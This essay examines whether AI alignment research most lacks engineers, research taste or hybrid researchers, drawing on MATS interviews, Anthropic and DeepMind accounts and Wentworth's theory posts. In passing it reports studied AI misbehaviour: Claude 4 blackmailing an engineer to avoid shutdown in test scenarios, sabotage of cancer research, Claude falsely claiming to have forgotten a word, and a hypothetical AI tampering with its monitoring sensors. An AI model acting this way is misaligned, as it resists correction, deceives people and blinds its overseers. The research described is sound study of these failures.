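# Are researchers fluent in both theory and engineering the bottleneck in alignment?

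## The three skills in dispute and what it means for one to be the bottleneck

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are very capable. Some of it is mathematics or argument, but most people in the field run experiments on existing AI models. This requires the ability to work out what to ask, to build and run the test, and to judge whether the test is worth running. People who hire and train alignment researchers disagree about which of these abilities the field most lacks. Some say the field most needs strong engineers, while others say it needs people who can tell which questions matter, or people who combine theory with engineering. The most recent interviews with employers point to a shortage of experienced supervisors.

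The answer affects where money and training places go. MATS is a program that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors and surveys employers about their needs. In a January 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Ryan Kidd of MATS said that the coming summer program would take 120 fellows, its largest group yet, and that the previous one had accepted 4 or 5 percent of applicants. Employers still told MATS that they had the money and the need to hire but could not find people who met their bar. A program like this should select on coding tests if employers are short of engineers, but those tests will pick the wrong people if the shortage is of people with good research judgment. Students face the same question, with less information, when they decide whether to spend the next year working in a large codebase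 or reading the alignment literature.

### One experiment, from worry to result

Theory, engineering and research taste are pretty tangled in a real project, even though they sound like three jobs. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) is an example from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The project started from the alarming observation that Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional test scenarios to avoid a shutdown. The team had yet to turn this worry into a research question, and did not know what caused the behaviour or which fixes would hold outside the scenarios where it had appeared.

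The team drew on theory to propose three explanations. Training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded behaviour like blackmail, training for other abilities might have caused it as a side effect, or the safety training might have had a gap. The third explanation rests on the idea that a language model first learns to continue text of every kind and only later learns to play one particular assistant. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chat, whereas in the blackmail scenarios the model acted on its own with software tools. The team reasoned that in situations the safety training didn't cover, the model would fall back on its earlier learning, treat the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story, and act as AIs tend to in science fiction.

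Alignment researchers call the next step formalization, which means turning a vague concern about AI behaviour into a precise question to test or prove. If the gap explanation is right, the model should behave worse when the AI in the scenario is not named Claude. It did in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, although it still misbehaved quite often when the AI was named Claude. Training on fiction about well-behaved AIs should also help, even if the stories do not target blackmail, and training on 14 million tokens (word fragments) of such fiction did help.

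Some design choices that look minor mattered. The team ran most experiments on two models whose initial training predated Anthropic's publication of the blackmail scenario, so the data from that training could not have included the publication. For most comparisons of training data, the team used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example responses, because it was quicker to repeat than reinforcement learning.

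The next skill was execution, which means building, running and debugging an experiment with a settled design. The team had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios resembling the test, used an AI judge to discard responses in which the model misbehaved, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts. Misbehaviour fell from 22% to 15%, a surprisingly small drop given that every transcript showed an assistant resisting a very similar temptation. The team then tried to improve the responses by adding instructions about ethics and transparency during generation and removing them before training. The best version reduced the rate to about 3%. The team took this to mean that a model learns more from responses that explain a good choice than from responses that only show it.

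An excellent engineer told to reduce the blackmail rate could reasonably have stopped there. The team continued because it saw blackmail as one symptom of a broader failure and suspected that training on near-copies of the test would fix only that symptom. This judgement was an example of research taste, and it proved correct, as training on near-copies did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. So the team built a dataset quite unlike the test, in which Claude advises users facing ethical dilemmas. Three million tokens of it worked as well as a test-like dataset 28 times the size, and the resulting model also scored better on a broad audit. The researchers then removed steps from their data pipeline to see which ones mattered. Without the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act, misbehaviour went back up to 19%.

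The mix of skills differs from project to project. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked why a team of AI agents often acts less safely than a single agent running on the same model. They took their theory from social psychology, where studies of bystanders had found that people in groups fail to do things they would do alone. The project took more engineering than a few training runs, because they wrote their own software, magelab, to run a manager agent and eight coder agents with separate roles and tools.

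To make the question measurable, the experiment had agents build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but it couldn't do both. Catching 95% means treating at least 27 of the 100 test patients at $4,000 each, which averages at least $1,080 across all 100. The finished program therefore shows which goal the agents gave up. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent.

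The design includes a second comparison agent that works alone and has two extra sentences in its instructions about its responsibility for safety. A less careful group would probably have skipped this agent. Several of the remedies the researchers tried on teams also mention safety, so without this comparison, a remedy could look good merely because it mentioned safety.

### What the words mean

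Theory, in this debate, means reasoning from general ideas about training, goals and incentives to a claim about what an AI system will do. It can be mathematical, but in both experiments above it was an argument in plain words with testable consequences. Engineering covers execution and the tools and code it depends on. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind drew roughly these lines in an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, treating software engineering, conceptual ability and research taste as three separate things.

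Research taste, the hardest of the three to define, is the ability to judge which questions, experiments and directions are worth pursuing before the results are in. MATS, reporting on 23 interviews from late 2025 with hiring managers, research leads and funders, described it as a job skill that involves spotting promising directions, scoping projects sensibly and setting priorities "without constant guidance".

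Taste can also mean agreement with one's colleagues, which is easy to confuse with the previous sense. *IdeaTaste* (2026), a benchmark for language models, measures this kind of taste by testing whether AI agents anticipate which problems and methods a human research community goes on to choose. It states clearly that a close match does not imply better research. Someone who says that alignment lacks taste often means that the field is working on the wrong things, and predicting the field's next papers perfectly would not help with that. The two senses are somewhat related, though. Expert reviewers who did not know which ideas came from AI judged the AI proposals that matched nothing in the later literature to be less feasible and less likely to succeed than human papers that were also unmatched.

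A hybrid researcher is a single person who can both reason from theory and build and run the experiments that test it. *Teaching Claude Why* has eleven authors, so the project shows that the work needs several skills, but not whether anyone on the team needed to have all of them.

### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

MATS sorts people differently, and its labels appear throughout the debate. They come from *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024) by yams, Jones and colleagues, which is based on 31 interviews with senior figures in the field.

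A Connector is a strong conceptual thinker who links theory to current experimental work. The report's examples are Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris, Evan Hubinger and Alex Turner. Kidd summarizes their role as opening up new lines of experimental work, and adds that they have usually already founded an organization or lead one.

An Iterator is a strong experimentalist who works in fast cycles of trial and result. Ethan Perez is the central example, and Neel Nanda, Chris Olah and Dan Hendrycks are others. When the host of The Cognitive Revolution suggested that Iterators were essentially machine learning engineers, Kidd corrected him, saying they are also scientists with strong research taste. An Amplifier is a technically competent person whose main contribution is managing, coordinating or communicating. The report names no individual Amplifiers, but it includes most of the staff of field-building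 organizations, such as MATS, in this group.

The report acknowledges earlier schemes. One is John Wentworth's team of a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillator", who draws out the others' ideas and writes them up. Another is the split between research leads and contributors. Shah (2021), in *FAQ*, explains that leads set research agendas and contributors carry out the projects. The report adds that few people fit one type purely and that experienced researchers tend to converge.

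These categories don't match theory, engineering and taste neatly, and a lot of the disagreement comes from that mismatch. Connectors are distinguished by choosing experiments based on their own theoretical models, but yams and colleagues write that most of them "still have the technical knowledge required to design and run experiments", which makes them partly hybrid by definition. Iterators can develop good taste by running many experiments, as the report suggests Perez has. Such an Iterator is also a hybrid, but of engineering and taste, and may have little interest in theory.

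So two people can agree that the field needs "hybrids" but want to hire different kinds of researchers. Answering a reader's question, the later MATS report's author wrote that labs now want a cross between a Connector and an Iterator, or at minimum an Iterator with exceptional taste. The first is a hybrid researcher in the full sense, but the second doesn't need any theory.

### Four claims under one word

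The word "bottleneck", like "hybrid", causes confusion. The careers organization 80,000 Hours defined it in a 2018 post about misunderstandings of "talent gaps" as the resource that a field most needs to make progress. A slightly stricter definition is more useful here. The bottleneck is the input whose increase would raise research output most, given the current supply of the others. People who call a skill the bottleneck often have evidence of something else, such as that employers request it most, that it is hardest to find, or that it takes longest to train. None of these means that a little more of that skill would raise output most.

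In the MATS interviews, Iterators were the type employers most often requested in 2024, but Connectors were the hardest to find. A CV or a timed coding test can show an Iterator's ability, whereas the most widely accepted way to recognize a promising Connector was weeks of conversation with several experts. Connectors also take the longest to train. A capable technical person from outside the field may need six months or more to become a useful Iterator. According to the report, Connectors have a long lead time, for which it gives no figure, and get better at reasoning about AI safety by doing a great deal of it.

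The value of adding one more researcher is a separate question, because it depends on who is already there. One reader of the 2024 report objected that each extra person on the same research direction adds less than the one before. One of the report's authors largely agreed, and guessed that five Iterators, one Amplifier and one Connector would get more done on interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models) than thirty Iterators would. This is an opinion, not a measurement, but comparing whole teams is the right way to approach the question.

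Requests are also a poor guide to value. As 80,000 Hours pointed out, an organization can put a very high value on keeping its recent hires and still be right not to look for more, because a hiring round takes time and carries risk.

Suppose a team can frame 6 good questions a month, run experiments on 3 of them, and properly interpret the results of 5. A question counts as output only when it has passed through all three stages, so the team finishes 3 a month. A theorist who raises the 6 to 10 would not increase output, and neither would a better interpreter. More engineering would, but only up to 5 a month, when interpretation becomes the bottleneck.

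Now suppose that AI coding tools triple the number of experiments to 9. Output rises only to 5, because interpretation now limits it. Another engineer would not increase the team's output, even if good engineers are as rare as before and the team is still advertising for one.

Real research is messier than this because the stages partly substitute for one another. A well-chosen question can be worth ten ordinary ones, and a clever design can save several experiments. But even this crude model shows how a hybrid can help. If framing a question, running an experiment and interpreting a result each took the same amount of time before the tools arrived, a theorist who could also run experiments would let the team frame 5 questions, run 4 and finish 4, without hiring anyone. Once the tools have arrived, that switch gains nothing. Output instead rises to 6 if an engineer runs three fewer of the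 9 experiments and uses the time to interpret one more result, since three experiments now take as long as one used to. The first switch requires someone with both theory and engineering skills, and the second requires an engineer who can judge what a result means.

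## The view that engineers and fast experimenters are the shortage

People who think the field mainly lacks engineers and fast experimenters believe that most alignment teams can frame questions faster than they can test them, like the hypothetical team that could frame 6 questions a month but run only 3 experiments.

### Anthropic's call for engineers in 2021

Andy Jones, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (November 2021) that the company would always like more researchers and operations staff, but that a shortage of great engineers was what limited its safety work. He said several other safety organizations he had spoken to held the same view.

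Jones's main reason was that the field had only recently become able to run experiments. Until 2020, people who worried about advanced AI could mostly only predict what might go wrong. Then OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that did surprisingly well on a surprisingly wide range of tasks. Jones didn't think GPT-3 was dangerous in itself, but he thought it might already have some of the problems people feared in later systems, and that solutions that worked on it might carry over. The experiments needed custom software of hundreds of thousands to millions of lines, and few people in AI safety had learned to work with code on that scale.

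This is the right kind of argument for a bottleneck because it concerns the balance between inputs. The field had spent years attracting people good at conceptual work, and then the work changed. Jones added that experiments should never be the whole field.

Jones also thought that the usual division of labour, in which researchers wrote a quick prototype and engineers cleaned it up, no longer worked. With large models, even the prototype takes serious engineering, so researchers have nothing to hand over until an engineer has done much of the work. He offered some anecdotes in support. The GPT-3 paper's first two authors were engineers. Some of Anthropic's purest engineers spent weeks studying learning curves, which show how a model improves during training, and one of its purest researchers spent a week rewriting the protocol that programs on different machines use to call one another.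 Jones suspected that the old picture led good engineers to apply for research jobs instead of engineering ones, and that employers then judged them on things they were worse at.

In *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers / Engineering at Anthropic*, Jones (2021) proposed that engineers test themselves by asking whether they could, with a few weeks' work, write a new feature or fix a serious bug in a major machine learning library such as PyTorch. If they could, he wrote, the major safety labs wanted to interview them that day. He liked the test because it was close to what he and his colleagues did all day. In a notice to the Women in Machine Learning mailing list that same month, he went further, writing that such pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase, which the maintainers review before accepting) were what "all our research reduces to".

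That last claim is too strong. Someone who fixes a bug in PyTorch knows what success looks like before starting, so the test measures execution and gives very little evidence of whether the person would choose a good experiment. Jones seems to have partly accepted this, because when he met engineers in person he also asked for their thoughts on AI and the future, and looked for a nuanced answer. But his only hard requirements were that a person be a great software engineer and easy to get on with. He listed experience with distributed systems, ease with current research papers and even thinking a lot about AI safety as nice to have.

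### Objections from the engineers who read it

Much of the pushback came from engineers who wanted to help but couldn't. One wrote that the jobs all seemed to require living in particular places. Another asked from Ukraine about remote work, and a third could only work part-time from home while raising a child. Jones confirmed that Anthropic required people to come in. The company's preference for having its staff together therefore caused part of its shortage, and it could have relieved some of that shortage by allowing remote work, without anyone training new engineers.

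A self-taught web programmer, more frustrated, wrote that the field had told people for years that this was an emergency while implying that only top-1% programmers able to live near San Francisco could do anything about it. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had recently received about 500 applications for a machine learning boot camp. Another reader asked how engineers could be scarce when most people at effective altruism meetups in the Bay Area and Boston seemed to be software engineers. Jones answered that many didn't know about the jobs, that their skills often didn't match, particularly in numerical and distributed systems, and that Anthropic wanted only very good engineers.

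That exchange narrows the claim a lot. Anthropic was short of the small group of engineers at the top of the profession, for whom every other technology company was also competing. It had enough people who could program, and even enough programmers who cared about AI risk. Jones had planned a companion post on how to reach that top level but found the subject much harder than he expected, which suggests a wide gap between a competent engineer and a useful one.

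One commenter worried that the question about the future of AI would select for people who sound thoughtful. Jones replied that it was meant only as a self-test for engineers and wasn't used that way in hiring. Another reader raised an objection that is harder to dismiss, asking why we should expect an engineer who joins a safety team to reduce the overall risk from AI if work at companies like OpenAI might increase it. The replies turned into an argument over the word "plausible" and didn't settle the question. The objection doesn't challenge Jones's account of what limited the work, but it does mean that a lab could remove its bottleneck without making the world safer.

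### What employers asked for in 2024

Jones spoke for one company and reported a few conversations with others. Two and a half years later, yams and colleagues consulted a much wider range of people for MATS. They conducted 31 interviews in the winter and spring of 2024, each lasting 30 to 120 minutes. The interviewees included senior researchers, heads of organizations, funders, strategists, social scientists and policy experts. All of them spoke anonymously, and the published report distills their consensus without attributing views to any person or organization.

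MATS originally set out to check the claim, often repeated in the field, that the main shortage was of research leadership. The interviewers found this somewhat true, mostly at mid-sized organizations that wanted more leadership capacity, and even there people skills often mattered more than deep insight. Most employers wanted Iterators, the fast experimentalists.

| Type of organization | Who it wanted, in order of priority |
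|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier labs | Iterators, then Amplifiers |
| Small technical safety organizations (under 10 staff) | Iterators, then machine learning engineers |
| Growing technical safety organizations (10 to 30 staff) | Amplifiers, then Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators, then Connectors |

Safety teams at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, had a large backlog of experiments they wanted to run and questions that nobody had yet formalized into experiments. This is why the labs most wanted experienced Iterators, who could design a series of experiments and move from one to the next without stopping to formalize each result.

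Nearly every role at these labs also required very strong software skills, partly because many developers would struggle with a codebase the size of Anthropic's or OpenAI's. The labs also valued these skills because almost everything they do runs on code written in-house, and colleagues can build on good code for years.

The small organizations are more revealing, because they ranked Iterators above machine learning engineers. They preferred someone who could write code and also interpret a strange result and decide what to run next over an engineer who could only implement what the founder asked for. So the strongest version of this view is that alignment is short of people who get through experiments quickly and learn from each one.

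These organizations had very little interest in Connectors. Typically, a Connector had founded the organization to pursue their own ideas and was hiring people to help test them. When MATS asked one interviewee whether the organization could use another person with big ideas, the interviewee said the ideas would have to be really good, because plenty of people offered ideas that weren't. Most organizations said they would make an exception for an experienced researcher with a strong record.

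Funders of independent research had a similar complaint. They saw plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals within a few promising existing directions and fewer speculative new agendas. yams and colleagues inferred that the funders would prefer that independent researchers work like Iterators. That seems reasonable, although a funder could also want a new agenda and dislike the ones proposed.

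Academics also wanted Iterators most, but they valued Connectors more than the labs or small organizations did. Frontier labs focus almost entirely on the transformer, the design behind current language models. Academics see it as one approach among many and prize work that connects it to older ideas and literature about artificial intelligence, which requires knowing both.

Growing organizations asked first for Amplifiers, who manage and coordinate. The need became strong at around 20 staff, when founders could no longer supervise everyone.

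### Why a young field might need so many experiments

In one author's replies to readers, the interviewees seem to favor Iterators even more strongly. Many had said things like "I want 50 more iterators", with 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. The author thought each of the research agendas involved could absorb more than a hundred Iterators if not for a shortage of managers and, to a lesser extent, money.

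The author explained the imbalance with a line that people in the field attribute to the physicist Paul Dirac, about a period just after relativity when second-rate physicists could do first-rate work. In a mature science, most of the easy experiments have been done, so finding a good one takes unusual insight. Alignment is young enough that many obvious experiments remain. Choosing well among them still helps, but a team that quickly works through many of them will probably learn more than one that spends the year looking for the best.

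But the author asked readers to take this argument as advice for at least the next few months, not as a claim that the field would never need more Connectors. The argument also depends on managers being available, since fifty Iterators with nobody to supervise them would get much less done. One reader doubted the method, comparing it to asking a company how many CEOs it wants.

### The engineering behind one interpretability paper

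Another reader, from Anthropic's interpretability team, thought the MATS report still undervalued engineers. The reader said that managers were the team's most important hire at the time, but that it also badly wanted research engineers, and that *Scaling Monosemanticity* would have been "completely, 100% impossible" without them. The MATS author replied that a research engineer is largely an Iterator with somewhat different technical skills.

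*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) is a good test of the claim because it lists who did what. The researchers wanted to find out which concepts Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use, represents internally. When a language model reads text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning, but the researchers suspected that concepts correspond to combinations of numbers, called directions, and that a model represents many more concepts than it has numbers.

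To recover the concepts, they trained a second, simpler network called a sparse autoencoder. It rewrites each list of activations x as a sum of features, where feature i has a strength fᵢ and a direction Wᵢ, and then tries to rebuild x from that sum. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖Wᵢ‖

where x̂ is the rebuilt list. The first term punishes errors in rebuilding, and the second punishes the use of many features at once, with λ setting the balance. The hope is that each feature then stands for one recognizable thing. The researchers trained three autoencoders of different sizes, the largest with about 34 million features. Among the features they found across the three were one for the Golden Gate Bridge, one for errors in computer code and one for flattering praise.

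The same team had already made this work on a tiny one-layer model. Nobody knew whether it would work on a large one, and the only way to find out was to build it. In this case, the researchers couldn't answer their question until the engineering was done.

Shuffling the training data was one of the obstacles. The autoencoder learns from recorded activations, and it picks up false patterns from their order unless they are shuffled. *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability*, a 2024 recruitment post from Anthropic, explains how this trivial step became a serious problem. By the time of the earlier, one-layer paper, the team had 100 terabytes of data. The team first divided the output among many jobs, but each job had to read the entire dataset to collect its share, which took hours and later days.

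In the replacement, each job reads only one slice, shuffles it and splits it into, for example, a hundred files. The first files from all the jobs together hold the first hundredth of the final order, though their contents still need to be shuffled together, and the same is true of each later set of files. This replaces one huge shuffle with a hundred smaller ones. Two rounds turn 100 terabytes into pieces of 10 gigabytes, which a single machine can shuffle in memory. The team found the basic method in a blog post and admitted that the problem wasn't new, but someone had to solve it, and many others like it, before the science could continue.

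The contribution statement in Templeton and colleagues lists many more of these tasks. Adly Templeton split the autoencoder's training across several chips. Jonathan Marcus built the core of a system for running large numbers of interdependent jobs on a computing cluster. Tom Conerly pushed the team to run a standard set of baseline experiments regularly, so that people could compare new results with them and notice if a change had broken something. He also sped up the tool for adjusting features by hand, which shortened the time between attempts.

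Andy Jones, who had written the 2021 appeal, extended the software so that researchers could insert altered activations into the model as well as record them. Recordings could show that a feature was active, but researchers had to insert altered activations to test whether it caused behaviour. In one test, a person asked Claude to forget a word. Claude can't do that, but by default it claimed that it had. When the researchers turned up a feature associated with internal conflict to twice its normal maximum, Claude repeated the word and explained that it was unable to forget it.

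Fourteen of the paper's 26 authors are listed in the statement under infrastructure, tools and core algorithms. That supports the Anthropic reader, but many of the fourteen also did the science. Jack Lindsey built the steering tool, led the steering experiments, and worked on the experiments to determine how large an autoencoder to train for a given amount of computing power. Trenton Bricken added support for images and also proposed including the size of Wᵢ in the penalty, one of the bigger improvements to the algorithm. With the penalty on fᵢ alone, an autoencoder could reduce it just by making every fᵢ small and every Wᵢ large. Templeton and Conerly then confirmed by experiment that the change helped. Someone who only implemented other people's designs would have been much less useful to this team.

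The paper would have been impossible without engineers, but that doesn't show that engineers were the scarcest input. It also needed computing power and the theory about directions, which other researchers had developed over several years. Engineering was so useful here because there was already a promising idea to apply it to. Anthropic describes its own history similarly, saying that its early interpretability papers needed relatively little engineering and that the team invested in heavier infrastructure only as experiments made it more confident in the method. At that point the team had 18 members and wanted at least five more senior engineers and two managers.

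Some of the remaining problems were not engineering problems. Templeton and colleagues could measure how well an autoencoder rebuilt the activations, but they had no agreed way to measure their real goal, whether the features described the model accurately. More engineers could have built a larger autoencoder, but the team would still have had no agreed way to tell whether it was better. They also thought that finding every feature with their current method would take much more computing power than training Claude had, so the field needed better algorithms.

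The demand for scale has still kept growing. The model in Anthropic's 2023 paper had one layer and 512 neurons. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has since described building the infrastructure to apply such techniques to Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

### Getting safety work into a product

Google DeepMind needs engineers for a different reason, according to Rohin Shah, who leads its AGI safety and alignment team. In an interview recorded in December 2025, Wiblin asked him which roles and skills were hardest to find. Shah answered that the team had a lot of ideas and knew what it needed to do, but that implementing it was harder. Over the past year or two, he said, the team had needed more people "who just want to do the obvious thing and land it" and fewer who wanted to find the ideal solution and write a paper about it. In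 practice, this meant focusing more on software engineering relative to machine learning research.

Shah attributes this to how a company builds a model like Gemini, Google's main AI model. Everyone's work has to go into a single set of weights, and the resulting model must follow instructions, speak many languages, run fast, behave safely and meet perhaps a hundred other demands. A change that improves safety can damage something apparently unrelated. For example, training examples that make the model more honest might make it worse at another task, and then the team can't use them until someone finds out why. That takes patience and a good knowledge of the system, and a new idea about honesty wouldn't help much. Filters outside the model are easier to change, but Shah said they can't solve every problem.

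The written summary published with the interview says that the team's bottleneck is implementation, not ideas. But in his own answer on hiring, Shah didn't call engineering the bottleneck. He said that conceptual ability, research taste and machine learning skills still mattered, because the team has to build good evaluations of its safety measures and avoid tuning the measures to pass those evaluations. Wiblin had asked about scarcity, but Shah mostly talked about what the team needed and didn't quite say that engineers were hard to find.

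Jones wanted engineers because researchers couldn't run their experiments without them, while Shah wanted them because the research had already produced more useful ideas than the company could put into its product. Shah's reason may matter more for making AI systems safer, since a safety technique only protects people if it is used in a model. But it is weaker evidence about what limits alignment research, and it comes from a team inside a very large company, whereas a small nonprofit has no product like Gemini to put its ideas into.

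The team still had similar priorities the following summer, when Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, expected a growing share of its effort to go into putting its research into practice. They wrote that they weren't looking for a single type of person. Some roles depended more on engineering skill than on research experience, but all researchers had to be fairly skilled engineers.

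Farquhar and Shah's idea of engineering skill, however, was very different from Jones's pull request. They cared mostly about how productive a person would be with strong coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code. They let applicants use these agents in every engineering interview and expected that most who chose not to would fail.

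## The view that research taste is the shortage

Once coding agents write and run most of the code, a team can easily run more experiments than it has good reasons to run. People who think research taste is the shortage believe that alignment is already close to this point. They would doubt that the hypothetical team frames 6 good questions a month. Most teams can always think of another experiment, but people who hold this view think few of those experiments would provide much evidence about whether a very capable AI is safe.

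### Four kinds of research work

David Demitri Africa states this view most directly in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (March 2026). He argues that AI is quickly taking over execution, and that the main bottleneck is now turning fuzzy concerns into precise questions and deciding which directions matter. He was probably writing for the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), since the note draws on evidence from inside the institute and gives advice on both in-house work and grants. MATS lists him as a research scientist at Resolution, a nonprofit that researchers from UK AISI and the research group Timaeus launched in June 2026.

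Africa thinks five properties determine how soon AI can take over a research task. Automation comes sooner if people can check the output easily, the task is well specified, feedback is fast, there is plenty of training data for that sort of work, and the task draws on few fields. These properties tend to go together, so he sorts research into four kinds.

| Kind of work | Alignment example | Africa's forecast in March 2026 |
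|---|---|---|
| Specified technical execution | Train a sparse autoencoder on a given layer with given settings | Almost fully automated within 6 to 12 months |
| Open-ended technical work within a domain | Work out what one of the autoencoder's features represents | Continued progress, with no wall in sight |
| Formalization | Decide what, precisely, a model's "persona" is | Modest help from AI, with no big jump within 18 months |
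| Conceptual and strategic judgement | Weigh many kinds of evidence to decide how far to trust a model | Probably the last to be automated |

Africa thinks most of his team's agendas are stuck at formalization, and the persona example shows how that can happen. A model's persona is roughly the character it plays. A researcher who thinks of it as a cluster in activation space could record activations from many conversations and look for groups. A researcher who thinks of it as an attractor, a state that a system returns to after a disturbance, could push the model out of character and measure whether it comes back. A coding agent could run either experiment overnight, and both might give clean results. But if the original worry was that a friendly assistant might turn hostile halfway through a long task, someone still has to judge which definition is relevant to that worry.

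AI can help by suggesting twenty definitions for a person to choose from. Africa guessed that working with AI this way would improve formalization about twofold. But he didn't expect AI to make the choice itself any time soon, so taste is the scarce part even within formalization.

### How much evidence Africa has

Africa's strongest evidence is about execution, and if anything he understates it. METR, an organization that measures AI abilities, estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. Africa started from an estimate of 14.5 hours, which he suspected was somewhat high, and assumed it would double every 129 days. That is about 2.8 doublings in a year, which brings it to roughly 100 hours. He describes this as four to five days, but that counts 24-hour days, and for a person it would be about two and a half working weeks.

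For the other kinds of work, Africa relies heavily on what he calls readouts, which seem to be summaries of private conversations. They include Adam Jones on how Anthropic automates its work, Rohin Shah on theoretical computer science, Joe Carlsmith on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe), and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Readers can't check what these people said or what they were asked. Africa cites Greenblatt in one place for the view that smart executors are a key labour bottleneck, and in another for the view that a lack of taste is the primary bottleneck. Both could be true in their original context, which readers can't see.

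Africa acknowledges gaps in the evidence. He describes the quantitative evidence on formalization as "Thin!" and asks whether anyone knows of good benchmarks. He calls the evidence on strategic judgement "mostly negative", meaning that people who expect AI to automate experiments haven't claimed that it will automate strategic judgement too. This is fairly weak support, because they may not have tried.

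His most concrete figure is that researchers on three of his own team's five agendas explicitly say they haven't found the right crisp questions. He doesn't name the three. The team's agendas seem to include several theory-heavy lines of work, where this problem is most likely. The figure is decent evidence about that team, but Africa's summary extends the conclusion to alignment research in general. Shah's team at Google DeepMind had plenty of ideas and struggled to put them into a product, so the conclusion doesn't hold everywhere.

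Africa's advice is nevertheless firm. He wants the field to stop funding implementation capacity and to invest in researchers with good taste and in the infrastructure that lets them direct large amounts of automated work. He wants grants to go to open-ended technical work and formalization. He makes exceptions for people who build tools or are unusually good at getting work out of AI models, and possibly for experienced managers. He attaches the words "at low confidence" to hiring many high-taste people but not to the cuts, which makes some sense because his evidence that execution is getting easier is much clearer than his evidence that taste is what teams lack.

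### Whether cheap experiments make taste more valuable

Africa also claims that good direction-setting matters more as execution gets cheaper. That depends on what the cheap experiments are for. A team that can run three thousand experiments instead of three might not need to choose them carefully, because it can try everything and keep what works. Africa reports some support for this. He cites Shah for the view that brute force can partly replace human intuition in machine learning, and he describes Anthropic as favouring, for example, ten experiments on weak models over one expensive experiment on a big model. Anthropic researchers have since found that automated alignment researchers, AI agents that propose and test ideas with little human help, could reduce deception in a model more than experienced researchers' ideas did.

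But those agents had a score to improve. Trying everything works only when there is a reliable way to pick out the good results, and formalization is difficult largely because there isn't one. UK AISI researchers add that the mistakes left in AI-generated work will tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch, and that a second AI reviewer may not help much because AI systems with shared training may make similar mistakes. Easier execution probably does make taste more valuable where nobody has a trustworthy score, but it could make taste less valuable where a good score exists.

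Some open-ended work also stays slow because it runs into problems that are hard to foresee, even when the question is well posed and the code is quick to write. Africa's example is Google DeepMind's work on debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposing sides so that a judge can spot errors. Even a very strong team with access to automation ran into such problems, including juries whose members' errors were too correlated. Solving them takes skilled technical people, whom Africa would still fund, so his proposed cuts are narrower than "stop funding implementation" suggests.

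Resolution's founders make a similar argument about mathematics, suggesting that choosing good definitions may be harder than proving theorems. They think current models have much less of this judgement than the best human researchers, who acquire it through long experience and intensive mentorship. They plan to put people with good taste in charge of a lot of automated work, much as universities give successful professors bigger labs. They also want world-class engineers to build the automation, so they expect to compete for engineers even though they designed the organization around scarce taste.

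### The argument that alignment lacks the right concepts

Africa seems to think good researchers could sharpen the field's questions using ideas that mostly already exist. Some theorists are more pessimistic and think nobody yet has the concepts needed to state the main problems.

John Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, compares most of the field to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. He attributes this mainly to selection. He imagines two newcomers with a few months of funding each. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows even when its developers can't check. She correctly realizes that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate and gets small but tangible results, so he stays and his funders keep paying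 him. Both act reasonably, but when people across the field make the same choices, most of those who remain are working on whatever shows progress, whether or not it matters.

Wentworth thinks newcomers also avoid hard problems. For example, an AI might tamper with the sensors its developers use to monitor it, so that they see nothing wrong and get no signal to train on. A newcomer who wonders how to manage without reliable sensors sees nowhere to start and, within seconds, goes back to an easier version of the problem. In Wentworth's experience, the people who do see where to start have roughly the technical ability of a physics postdoc. He thinks the field brings in too few of them because it recruits through effective altruism student clubs.

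The selection argument is good. It explains how a field could publish more every year, keep its funders happy and still neglect its most important problems, though it doesn't establish that this has happened. Wentworth acknowledges that the easy problems could in principle be the right ones, but he mostly assumes they aren't and points to other posts for the argument. The flinching argument is harder to assess because he expects anyone who flinches to have a rationalization ready, so a researcher would struggle to prove him wrong.

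A later reviewer objected that much of this supposed streetlighting is sensible prioritization of problems people can make progress on. They thought most of the post was a complaint that the average researcher's taste differs from Wentworth's. Another reviewer found the streetlight argument insightful but thought people with well-developed taste could do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the big problem.

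Wentworth's *The Plan* (2025) explains why he thinks theory has to come first. Engineering tends to work well where people already understand the foundations, because otherwise there are too many things to try and trial and error usually fails. He most wants to understand abstraction. To look inside an AI and check its goals, developers need to know what form its concepts take and whether these match human ones.

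His standard example is a box of gas. Every collision between molecules magnifies an observer's uncertainty about their motion, so after a short time almost nothing about the starting arrangement helps predict what the gas will do. The exceptions are the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box, which the collisions don't change. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would all have to summarize the gas with these same few numbers. Wentworth hopes that many other concepts are natural in this sense.

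He and his collaborators have turned part of this hope into mathematics, with an object they call a natural latent. Take two parts of a system, X₁ and X₂, such as two distant regions of the gas, and a summary Λ, such as the temperature. Λ is a natural latent if an observer can work it out, at least approximately, from either part alone, and if the two parts carry no further information about each other once Λ is known:

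P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

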